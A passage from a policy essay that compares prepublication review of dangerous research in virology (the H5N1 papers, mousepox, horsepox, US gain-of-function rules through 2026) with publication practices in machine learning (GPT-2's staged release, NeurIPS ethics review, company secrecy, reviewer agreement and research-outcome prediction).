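
The board gave several reasons for its reversal. Most importantly, after reading the revised manuscripts and questioning the researchers, the majority concluded that the mutations described did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The papers therefore did not seem to give anyone a usable weapon in the near term.

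The majority also rated the benefits more highly than before. New field data suggested that knowing these mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in birds, pigs and people, and choose strains for vaccines. Preparing for a pandemic depends on countries sharing information, and the board feared that withholding the papers would make other countries see the United States as keeping useful health information to itself. Members also heard a classified security briefing, but outsiders cannot judge how much it influenced them.

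Kawaoka offered his own explanation in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. He said his team had shown that viruses already in circulation needed very few changes to spread in this way, which made the findings more urgent for public health. But the same fact had earlier been a reason to withhold the papers, because, according to Imperiale and Casadevall, the small number of changes was what had made them so alarming.

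The six members in the minority disagreed that the danger had shrunk. They considered Fouchier's revised paper "immediately and directly enabling" and thought his altered viruses appeared as harmful as the original strain. They were less worried about Kawaoka's work because his team had used milder strains. The six also doubted the benefits, because viruses in nature might evolve differently from those in the laboratory, and watching for the published mutations could then distract from more important ones. They also thought surveillance at the time was too weak to catch a highly transmissible flu before it spread.

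Eighteen experts had the same manuscript and could put questions to its author, but they still disagreed about whether the virus in it was as lethal as the original. Laboratories can measure a virus's lethality, but reviewers of a new training method would have to predict what other people's models could do with it, so they seem unlikely to agree more often.

The board had judged drafts that left an important point unclear, and it corrected itself when it learned more, so the reversal doesn't show that the December advice was careless. Hearing the authors properly before the first ruling might have prevented months of argument. Because there was no system for managed access, members who were still worried in March had to choose between releasing the methods to everyone and releasing them to no one.

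The delay was too short for anyone to build a defence against a new pandemic flu, and governments used it mainly to write rules. About 40 flu researchers also agreed to stop this kind of work, and Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, dates the end of their pause to January 2013. The pause probably did more than the cuts would have, since it stopped the field from producing more such results during the debate.

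### The case for openness

Supporters of publication argue that health officials need this information more than attackers do. The board expected the information to improve assessments of circulating strains and decisions about vaccine stockpiles. Imperiale and Casadevall write that scientists who favour such experiments have since cited the experiments' value for surveillance. Opponents reply that the experiments are too risky to justify morally, however valuable the data are.

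The COVID-19 pandemic provides a much larger example of useful openness. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* credits the swift sharing of knowledge, starting with the virus's genome, with a central role in the period's scientific advances, including the vaccines. This is strong evidence for publishing the genome of a virus that is already infecting people, because secrecy would have hindered defenders and protected nobody. It is weaker evidence for publishing how to make a virus that does not yet exist outside a laboratory, where the benefits depend on a similar virus evolving in nature.

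### Mousepox, botulinum and horsepox

Three other cases went wrong, or nearly so, in different places.

In 2001 Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive for rodents reported that a mousepox virus they had altered killed many mice, including vaccinated ones. Others worried that the same approach could make smallpox, a related virus, deadlier. A funder reading the original proposal would have seen a plan for pest control. The danger appeared only in the results, when only the paper was left to review.

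In 2013 *The Journal of Infectious Diseases* received a report of a new botulinum toxin that the available antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. It published the paper without the toxin's genetic sequence and promised to withhold the sequence until an antidote existed. Later work found that existing antitoxins did neutralise the toxin, and the sequence became public. Imperiale and Casadevall call the journal's decision responsible, given what the editors believed at the time, but point out that without the sequence other scientists could neither check the claim nor start on countermeasures. Withholding it therefore delayed the discovery that existing antitoxins worked. The obvious remedy would have been a quick test by a few trusted laboratories. Similarly, the outside cryptographers who had Anthropic's full lattice results in 2026 needed only two weeks to judge them.

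In January 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published a Canadian team's synthesis of horsepox, another relative of smallpox. Critics objected that the paper could help someone recreate smallpox, which survives only in two guarded laboratories. A private drug company had paid for the work, so American rules on federal grants did not apply. By the time the journal's reviewers approved the paper, the team had already made the virus and word of it had spread.

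*Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* considers horsepox, the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic flu virus, and work on two strains of bird flu, H5N1 and H7N1. In each case, the editors, journal committees or outside boards eventually favoured publication.

### How often review changes a paper

The available figures show that journals flagged very few papers during routine review. Rappert reports that after the American Society for Microbiology adopted the 2003 guidelines, its journals sent three of 16,000 sampled manuscripts, or about one in 5,300, for extra biosecurity review. Nature Publishing Group received 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 and identified 28, or about one in 2,600, as having dual-use potential. It rejected none of them for that reason.

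Many journals made little effort to identify dual-use papers. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey in which David Resnik and colleagues contacted 400 life-science journals and heard back from 155. Only 7.7% of those had a written policy on dual-use papers, and 5.8% had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled papers that turned out to be dual-use without ever having heard the term.

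Imperiale and Casadevall write that journals almost always publish flagged papers in full, usually after asking for more detail about safety precautions, and often with an editorial that stresses the work's scientific value. The botulinum paper is the prominent exception. The H5N1 papers appeared with changes to the text but still included their methods.

The low numbers may mean that dangerous papers are rare or that reviewers miss them. Rappert gives some reason to suspect the latter. After 2001 the United States increased spending on biodefence research by billions of dollars, much of it for the kind of work most likely to raise concern, yet reviewers still flagged very little. However, the head of the NIH institute that distributed much of the money reportedly said that in recent decades NIH had never concluded in hindsight that a project it funded should not have been funded or published.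 This is some reassurance, although NIH was judging its own decisions.

These figures are encouraging for machine learning because a review that stops one paper in several thousand for a closer look hardly burdens a field. But they don't include an estimate of how many dangerous papers got through, because nobody rechecked the papers the editors let through.

### American rules from 2012 to 2026

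The US government issued its first policy on dual-use life science in March 2012, during the H5N1 dispute, and has rewritten the rules repeatedly since. Much of the argument has been about "gain-of-function" research. The term strictly means any work that gives an organism a new property, but in this debate it usually means making a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread.

| Date | What the government did |
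|---|---|
| 2012 | Told federal agencies to review research they funded on 15 listed agents and toxins, if it involved any of seven kinds of experiment |
| 2014 | Required universities and other institutions to review such work themselves |
| 2014–2017 | Paused funding for some gain-of-function experiments, after new papers and a series of safety lapses in government laboratories |
| 2017 | Issued guidance on funding work with potential pandemic pathogens, and lifted the pause |
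| May 2024 | Combined the separate rules in one broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025 |
| May 2025 | Ordered a replacement for that policy and suspended funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research |
| July 2026 | Replaced all the earlier policies |

The 2024 policy was fairly well received. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of risky pathogen research, gave it an A minus and found it clearer and more specific than the older guidance (Zimmer and Mueller, *New York Times*, 2024). His main complaint was that the government would not tell the public much about the research it reviewed.

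The policy never took effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, institutions had already prepared for it when President Trump signed an executive order on 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to start. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, and the office missed that deadline by more than ten months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

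The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines as research that has at least one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful or easier to spread, and could seriously harm society. Research that might lead to one of these outcomes can still receive federal funding, but only after the following review.

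1. The lead scientist assesses the proposal and attests in writing whether it could fall under the policy.
2. If it could, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution weigh its risks and benefits before applying for the grant.
3. If the agency is considering the proposal, they write a fuller assessment and a plan to change the experiment and protect sensitive information.
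4. A single review body for the whole government makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable, or 30 in urgent cases.
5. The agency decides. If it funds the work, the institution's committee checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan.

The new review body may also audit, at random, up to a quarter of the proposals whose authors declared no danger. A scientist or institution can lose current federal funding over a false declaration, and eligibility for more for up to five years. In nearly every earlier scheme, including the NSA's, nobody examined what authors chose not to flag. If journals had audited even one in a hundred unflagged papers, there would now be some evidence of how many dangerous ones they missed.

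The policy is much less strict about publication. Journals "should consider" setting up procedures for papers on potentially dangerous research, and authors need to describe their precautions in a cover letter only if the journal asks. Purely computational work is mostly exempt, even when it involves designing new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. Review begins when someone proposes to make the design in a laboratory. The science office will convene a group to monitor developments that combine biology and AI.

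This policy governs as of December 2026, but parts of the review system it sets up may not yet be working. The government review body was due by 18 October and the agencies' guidance to institutions by 17 November. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. The May 2025 funding suspension continues until agencies have issued their guidance and the review mechanisms exist. In early September, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, NIH was still preparing its own requirements and holding all the projects it had flagged. Given how late the policy itself was, it would not be surprising if these dates slipped too.

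### Review at funding or at publication

After the H5N1 affair, NSABB concluded that reviewers should look for danger early in the research rather than wait for a finished manuscript, and later policies have all followed this advice. By publication, the experiment is over, colleagues have heard about it, and a reviewer can change only the text. Before the work begins, a funder can ask for a different experiment, perhaps with a milder strain, or refuse to pay.

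Authors can also get around a journal more easily than a funder. Imperiale and Casadevall point to preprint servers, which post papers before peer review, and to predatory journals, which will publish almost anything for a fee. A scientist who needs a grant to run a laboratory has no comparable way around a funder. Automated screening of preprints might make journals somewhat harder to bypass.

It is less clear that review at the funding stage finds more of the dangerous work than journal review does, because one large funder flagged similarly few cases. The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, began screening grant applications for dangerous research in 2005. Rappert reports that by the end of 2006 it had identified three proposals that needed closer scrutiny and judged that none was a concern on balance. Between 2009 and early 2014 it flagged two more and rejected both on scientific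 merit.

The American suspension of 2025 caught far more. Forty projects were still on hold when the new policy came out, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). But tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and some of the halted work concerned antibodies with no direct link to a dangerous pathogen. A broad definition will always catch more projects, and the tuberculosis cases suggest that much of the halted work was harmless. The total is therefore little evidence of whether funders are better than editors at recognising danger.

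Mousepox is the hardest case for review at funding, because the proposal contained no sign of the danger. To deal with such surprises, the 2026 policy requires scientists to assess their work continuously. If a project unexpectedly looks like dangerous gain-of-function research, they must halt it at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. This seems right in principle, but scientists have to report a result that could end their project and is sometimes the most exciting of their careers.

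So early review helps mainly because reviewers can do more about the problems they find. It also depends on the reviewer controlling something the researcher needs. Federal funding gives American agencies that leverage over most academic virologists, but it gave them none over the horsepox team. Large AI companies pay for their own capability research, so a rule attached to government grants wouldn't reach them either.

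### Lists and judgment

The 2012 and 2014 rules used a list of pathogens and toxins. A list gives reviewers a definite test, whether a laboratory works with a listed virus, and lets scientists find out in advance whether the rules apply to them. Without a list, they have to rely on judgment. Imperiale and Casadevall, who helped to write NSABB's definition of research of concern, later concluded that its phrase "reasonably anticipated" required a risk assessment that most scientists, reviewers and editors could not make. They also suspect that the board itself did not know what a problematic paper would look like until it saw the two H5N1 papers.

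Yet they also criticize lists. Most microbes that could threaten people are not on any list, and Zika became a pandemic threat with little or no warning from experts. They compare a list-based policy to searching under the lamppost. Such a policy can delay useful research on the listed agents while other dangers go unnoticed.

The 2026 policy dropped the list of agents and covers any biological agent. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes its approach as centred on the potential consequences of research. Scientists complained at once that they could not tell what the policy allowed. Lipsitch, who had praised the clarity of the 2024 rules, said its implementation could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns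 Hopkins University who had also been broadly positive in 2024, thought the new policy was meant to discourage all kinds of research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that the policy's broad categories would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

The government did keep a list of outcomes, however. Six of the seven kinds of experiment that the National Academies named in 2003 reappear in some form in the 2026 definition, including those that make a pathogen able to defeat vaccines, resist treatment or infect new species. Biologists have disagreed for over twenty years about which organisms to cover and who should decide, but their idea of which results are dangerous has been fairly stable. Capability research has no organisms to list, so its reviewers would need a list of outcomes from the start.

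## How openly machine learning publishes, and its attempts at restraint

In machine learning, the public often sees a dangerous result before a funder or an editor does, whereas in virology the funder or editor usually sees it first. Machine learning authors typically post a finished paper on arXiv, a free preprint server, and submit it to a conference at about the same time. Volunteer moderators at arXiv check that a submission belongs on the server and looks like real scholarship, but not whether its results are correct or dangerous.

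Conferences matter more than journals in machine learning, and the three main ones are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. NeurIPS takes submissions in May and meets in December, so a paper can circulate for seven months before its authors present it. ICLR lets anyone read submissions while reviewers are still judging them, so the whole field could read a paper before an agency objected to it. In 1982 the NSA was already worried that a journal's referees might do so.

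Researchers also release code and weights on public websites and summarise their results on social media. Some important work bypasses conferences. Muon, an optimizer that roughly halved training computation in one set of experiments, first appeared in late 2024 as public code and a blog post by Keller Jordan and collaborators. A reviewer who watched only preprints and conferences would have missed it until other groups wrote papers about it, and by then anyone could use it.

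### How many papers a reviewer would face

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that submissions to arXiv, which also covers physics, mathematics and other sciences, rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. AI tools that speed up research are part of the reason. Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold over the same two years, according to Avasthi (2026). arXiv responded by limiting each person to two submissions a month from 1 October, a policy Avasthi criticises. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 that October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

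The conferences have grown too. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025 (NeurIPS, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025). ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting and needed 18,054 reviewers (ICLR, 2026). This year NeurIPS accepted 7,896 papers, ICML 6,352 and ICLR 5,355, a total of 19,603 (Sokolov and Kogan, *NeurIPS 2026*, 2026).

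A first sort might be feasible, even though these numbers make a review look hopeless. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 21,575 NeurIPS submissions of 2025 would take about 5,400 hours, or roughly three people working full time for a year. If they then flagged papers at the rate Nature's journals flagged biology papers, one in 2,600, about eight would need a closer look. Choosing the right eight is much harder than reading all the submissions, and 15 minutes is enough only to set aside obviously harmless work.

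Conferences would be a risky place to do this sorting. While ICLR's reviewers were discussing the 2026 submissions, someone exploited the review software and released the names of authors and reviewers for a large share of the papers. ICLR then received reports of threats, harassment and attempts at collusion, and reset the review scores. A panel that held unpublished dangerous results would need much better security.

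### Why researchers publish

Machine learning researchers fought for open publication. In 2001, forty people resigned from the editorial board of the journal *Machine Learning* in protest at its restrictions on access and backed a free alternative. The nonprofit Partnership on AI counts the move to open access as one of the field's major successes. Openness lets other groups repeat experiments and catch mistakes, and lets newcomers learn from current work.

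Publishing openly also helps researchers' careers. Published papers are the main evidence of what a researcher can do, so a strict review can drive people away. Partnership on AI gives the hypothetical example of a talented young researcher who picks an employer without a review process because publishing everything is better for their prospects.

Companies had their own reasons to publish openly. *Publish or profit* (Hemmadi, 2024) reports that American technology firms hired many academics in the mid-2010s and let them keep publishing. At ServiceNow, a business software company, the research group helps convince customers and potential recruits that the company is serious about AI. Cohere, a Canadian developer, worked with thousands of independent researchers on Aya, a model that handles 101 languages, and released the model and its data. What Cohere learned also improved its commercial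 products. A company that gives away software for building models can also gain influence, because much of the field may come to depend on it.

### GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI made the field's best-known attempt at restraint with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse cheaply and in bulk. It published a paper on the method at once but released the model in stages, as four versions with different numbers of weights, also called parameters.

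| Date in 2019 | What OpenAI released |
|---|---|
| 14 February | The paper and the smallest version, with 124 million parameters |
| May | A version with 355 million |
| 20 August | A version with 774 million |
| 5 November | The full version, with 1.5 billion |

OpenAI also withheld the training code and the training data, which was text from about eight million web pages. It did not release the full model to the public for almost nine months. In the meantime, it gave the larger versions to a few university groups, which studied possible misuse and ways to detect machine-written text.

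In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had built a copy of GPT-2 and would release it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others, and the copy turned out to be weaker than the original. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, released their own version with 1.5 billion parameters. It had taken about $50,000 worth of computing, which Google provided free. They argued that withholding the model achieved little because it was easy to copy, and that researchers needed such models to build defences. That week OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

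So the release plan gained about six months before a comparable model was public. That time might have been shorter if Leahy's copy had been better, or if he had been less willing to listen.

In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A survey by its partners at Cornell University suggested that readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the version released in August. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but the company considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI also concluded that it was difficult but possible for laboratories to coordinate, since Hugging Face, which hosts models, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had adopted similar staged releases.

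The absence of misuse is hard to interpret. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or the model may never have been very dangerous, as critics who accused OpenAI of seeking publicity said at the time. GPT-2 is also weak evidence about reviewing capability research, because OpenAI published the research and held back the finished model. The paper showed every competent group that making a language model bigger and training it on more text worked remarkably well.

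OpenAI didn't repeat the experiment with its next model. It published a paper on GPT-3 in 2020, never released the weights, and sold access to the model instead.

### Impact statements and ethics review at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement on the work's wider impact, covering its ethical aspects and its possible effects on society, good and bad. Authors who saw no foreseeable consequences could say so. The requirement made authors think about harm but left them to judge their own work.

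Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos published an analysis of a sample of 300 of these statements in 2021. The statements covered themes including bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, and authors differed greatly in how specific they were and how certain they sounded. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues, who collected the statements from all the accepted papers, concluded in 2022 that authors had needed better incentives and clearer guidance. NeurIPS had already replaced the compulsory statement in 2021 with a checklist that also asks about reproducibility and research ethics.

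The 2020 ethics review had more force. Technical reviewers could flag a paper they were otherwise inclined to accept, and ethics specialists would then examine it. According to the programme chairs, 13 papers went through this process. The conference rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition of changes such as removing a problematic dataset or discussing the risks more clearly.

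Thirteen papers out of 9,467 submissions is about one in 730, a higher rate than the biology journals reported. But this review could not keep anything secret, because an author whose paper NeurIPS rejected for ethical reasons could still post it on arXiv, and might have done so months earlier. The conference still has some influence over how authors behave, because a place on its programme is prestigious.

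The imaginary paper on halving training costs would also have passed easily. It uses no personal data and targets no group of people. Its author could truthfully write that cheaper training saves energy and helps poorer universities, and perhaps add a sentence about misuse.

### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

In May 2021, after two years of workshops and consultations, Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations:

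1. Researchers should report more in their papers, including what is new, why they did the work, its likely consequences and how much computing power it took.
2. They should make discussion of consequences a normal part of research.
3. Research leaders should review possible consequences earlier in a project.
4. They should commend researchers who point out harms.
5. Conferences and journals should consider consequences in peer review.
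6. They should also set up a separate process to evaluate papers by risk.

The first recommendation is useful for capability research because a reviewer of a new training method needs to know how large an improvement the authors claim and how much computing power they used to test it. The white paper adds that researchers have more responsibility to consider impacts when their contribution is larger. This principle would direct attention to the rare large advances.

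Conferences have gone furthest in following this advice. In 2025 NeurIPS had 641 ethics reviewers alongside 21,921 technical ones, and its 2026 handbook includes a code of ethics that covers the broader effects of research. The Partnership deserves only part of the credit, because NeurIPS had begun both the ethics review and the checklist before the white paper came out. The field seems to have made little progress on the harder problems that the paper left open, such as sorting research by level of risk and creating advisory bodies. It still has no common scale that an author could use to judge whether a training method needs a second opinion.

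The recommendation to review work earlier was for company managers to examine their own research for harm. Many companies tightened internal review in the following years, but for a different reason.

### The companies close up

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 showed how much money there was in selling models. ChatGPT was built on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers had published in 2017. Early in 2023 Google told its researchers that they could publish AI papers only after the company had a chance to use the findings in its products, according to a Washington Post report that Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* summarises. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that year that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly. He argued that very powerful AI was coming and that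 it made no sense to open-source it because of the danger.

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, went further. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) recounts an April 2025 Financial Times report, based on accounts from seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the company had made it harder to publish. "Strategic" papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper deserved publication. In an extract reposted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), one researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that the papers DeepMind blocked entirely included those with sensitive information about Gemini,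 Google's family of models, and those with comparisons that made Gemini look bad.

Companies have also become less open about finished models. According to Stanford University (2025), whose researchers score AI companies on transparency, Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 came so late that British lawmakers questioned it. Meta and OpenAI led the transparency ranking in 2023, but in 2025 they were last and second to last among the six companies scored every year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size, amount of data or training time of several of their most resource-intensive systems.

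In June 2026 The Information described frontier companies as publishing less research, and reported that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, was encouraging academics to publish openly in response. The amount of research withheld is hard to measure. Outsiders cannot count the papers a company blocks, and the number it publishes is a poor guide, because a company can send dozens of minor papers to NeurIPS while keeping its best training method secret.

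### Who still publishes recipes

Chinese developers that release their models' weights now provide many of the most detailed public recipes for large models. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model describes the architecture, the training process and the processor time used for training, about 2.8 million hours. A month later, its report on R1 explained how the company had taught a model to reason step by step by rewarding correct answers. Within days, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the effect in a small model on a number puzzle, using less than $30 of computing. The recipe for using Muon in large models also came out with a Chinese model, Moonlight.

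These companies publish a good deal about their training methods but generally keep their training data private. DeepSeek and Alibaba both scored in the bottom half of Stanford University's openness ranking, which covers more than training methods.

Universities and nonprofits publish training recipes too. The Allen Institute for AI releases the data, code and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models, which makes them more open than almost any model from a large company.

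China also leads the world in the number of AI publications, according to the AI Index, and it produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021. An American rule on publication would not apply to Chinese developers, and the largest American laboratories already withhold much of what it would cover. The rule would therefore mainly affect universities, nonprofits and the smaller companies that still share their methods.

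### Is company approval already prepublication review?

DeepMind's procedure has most of the parts of prepublication review. Someone other than the authors reads the paper before publication and can delay or stop it. The six-month wait is three times as long as the sixty days the government gave itself to decide on Adleman's cryptography results. DeepMind's employees work under these rules, which suggests that researchers will accept review when the job provides a salary and a great deal of computing power.

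According to press accounts, DeepMind's reviewers ask whether a paper would help competitors or embarrass the company, but not whether it would be dangerous. A dangerous paper with no commercial value could therefore pass, and a harmless one could fail because it showed a rival's model doing better. Partnership on AI shared Crootof's worry that companies would use danger as a pretext for commercial secrecy. DeepMind's reported rules at least do not use that pretext.

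However, commercial and safety reasons often favor withholding the same research. The training methods most worth hiding from competitors are also the ones that would do most to spread powerful AI if published. Cohere told Hemmadi that it withholds some performance improvements for both business and safety reasons, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counts.

A company that keeps a cheaper training method secret gives the public some protection, at least for a while, from small groups that might misuse it. But this doesn't protect the public from the company itself, which can use the method to train a more capable model that outsiders understand less well.

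*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (Reuters, October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had also sought significant control over what outside evaluators of their models could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. A company that decides alone what is too sensitive to publish can hold back safety results that the public needs.

Company approval could still be a starting point. Companies already have the staff, and researchers are used to submitting their papers, so adding a check for danger would take little extra work. Someone who does not profit from secrecy would have to take part, and the company would have to publish results that its reviewers found safe even if its sales department objected. No large laboratory has an obvious commercial reason to agree to publish such results.

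### Three fields compared

Machine learning is far larger than cryptography was in 1980, but size may be the smaller problem, because an initial screening of papers would need few people. The bigger problems are that the danger is poorly defined and that the people best able to judge it work for companies with a stake in the answer.

| | Cryptography around 1980 | Virology | Machine learning now |
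|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | A few dozen | Many thousands, though only about 40 joined the flu pause of 2012 | Tens of thousands; NeurIPS alone had 21,921 technical reviewers in 2025 |
| Papers a year | Fewer than 100 | Tens of thousands, of which journals flag very few | 19,603 at the three main conferences in 2026, plus other papers, preprints and blog posts |
| Who can judge | The NSA | Specialists, who split 12 to 6 over one flu paper | Mainly staff at large companies, who can test a method at full scale |
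| How definite the danger is | Definite: a paper may help someone break or strengthen particular codes | Fairly definite: a known organism with effects that laboratories can measure | Vague: it depends on what other people later train and how they use it |
| Who controls funding | Mostly government agencies | Mostly governments, with some charities and companies | Companies for the largest models; governments and companies for university work |

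## Whether reviewers can tell in advance which ideas are dangerous

Reviewers of capability research must judge whether a paper's idea works, since many promising ideas in machine learning fail, and whether it still helps at the scale of the largest models, since a trick that helps only small ones changes little. They must also judge whether publishing it would do more harm than good. Most of the available evidence concerns only whether ideas work, and very little of it comes from reviewers who were looking for danger.

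### How often reviewers agree

As chairs of NeurIPS in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence had two committees separately review about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions, chosen at random. Their paper *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) looks back at the experiment. NeurIPS repeated it on a larger scale in 2021, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) analyses the results.

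| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected if they had accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | About half | About half |

The committees did only slightly better than chance. Some of the disagreement concerned borderline papers that could reasonably have been accepted or rejected. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted near-misses as agreement, the share of conflicting decisions in 2021 fell to 16%.

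The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021 one set of committees chose 29 of the duplicated papers for talks or other special attention, and the other set chose 25. Only three papers were on both lists. This counts against prepublication review, which also has to pick a few papers out of thousands.

Reviewers are not very good at predicting influence either. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared the reviewers' scores with later citations. Among the 414 accepted papers, they found no significant correlation (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Reviewers had also answered a question about whether a paper might have a major impact, and the correlation between those answers and citations was slightly higher, at 0.16. One rejected paper was later cited more than all but two of the accepted ones.

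Among rejected papers, the scores did correlate weakly with later citations (0.22). Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers are better at spotting weak papers than strong ones, which supports using a quick first sort to set aside minor work. But citations measure influence on other researchers, not danger. A few specialists looking for one kind of danger might well agree with each other more often than volunteers who have to weigh novelty, rigour and clarity together.

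Authors are unreliable judges of their own work too. In 2021 NeurIPS asked authors to rank the papers they had written together, and co-authors disagreed about a third of the time. That is a problem for any scheme that relies on authors to flag their own results.

### Word2vec and the transformer

Word2vec turns each word into a list of numbers, so that words with similar meanings get similar lists. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method, which could learn good lists from 1.6 billion words in less than a day. ICLR rejected the paper that year, and it appeared there only as a workshop poster. According to CIIRC, the Czech research institute where he led a team, Mikolov later said the rejection made him think about how hard it is for reviewers to predict a paper's impact.

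*Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, a follow-up paper, got into NeurIPS the same year, though one reviewer called its improvements "incremental extensions" and did not consider them significantly original. The paper has since been cited more than 40,000 times and won the conference's Test of Time award.

Two of the reviewers also complained that the comparison with older methods was unfair because the new model had trained on far more data, up to 30 times more by one reviewer's count. The authors replied that the method was the best choice because it was fast enough to use so much data. The reviewers had noticed the advantage of scale but treated it as a flaw in the experiment.

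In the reviews NeurIPS published of *Attention is All you Need*, the 2017 transformer paper, one reviewer called it a "clear accept" and expected it to have a significant impact on language processing almost instantly. The reviewer noted that many people were already trying to replicate it, but found none of the underlying techniques strikingly novel and credited the way the paper combined them.

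These reviewers could see that the idea worked and would matter in their field. But they discussed it as a contribution to translation and similar language tasks, and nothing they wrote suggests that they foresaw general-purpose AI. Nobody had asked them whether the idea was dangerous, and if asked, they would probably have cleared it.

The most enthusiastic reviewer had spent a long time rebuilding the model and found important settings in the code that the paper left out. A reviewer with 15 minutes per paper could not do that.

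Famous cases of reviewers underrating important papers can mislead, because nobody collects the reviews that correctly called a paper incremental. Still, these cases show that "not very original" is a poor reason to approve a paper without close scrutiny.

### Predicting results before the experiment

Reviewers may struggle to predict even which of two ideas works better. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked 25 researchers in language processing to read descriptions of two ideas from published work and predict which had scored higher on a set of standard tests. Five people judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes per pair, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing. Using only the judgments of the best researcher on each topic, picked with hindsight, raised accuracy to just 60%.

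Wen and colleagues also built an automatic predictor by training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and giving it a tool for searching the literature. It was right on 29 of the same 45 pairs (64.4%). That is weak evidence by itself, because random guessing would get between 16 and 29 right about 95% of the time. Its score of 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs is much stronger evidence. Models without this training did no better than chance.

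*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result with a much smaller model. After training on past results, the model picked the better idea 77.1% of the time, against 61.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5, although the data excluded pairs with nearly equal scores. A review body could train a predictor like this itself, since it can be trained on published papers.

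A reviewer of capability research most needs to know how large an idea's effect will be, and choosing between two ideas doesn't reveal that. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) therefore tested numerical predictions in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* They had AI models propose 288 changes to programs for eight past data-science competitions, then ran the changes. Five leading models predicted each new score from the idea, the existing program and the code for the change.

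Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It correctly predicted 82% of the time whether a change would help or hurt, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). Under simple statistical assumptions, picking the idea that a model ranks highest yields, on average, √R² of the gain from the best idea in the batch, or about 70% for Opus 5.5. The weakest model, Kimi K3, had an R² of 0.13. Accuracy also varied greatly by task. Opus 5.5 scored 0.94 on classifying abusive comments but 0.39 on identifying dog breeds.

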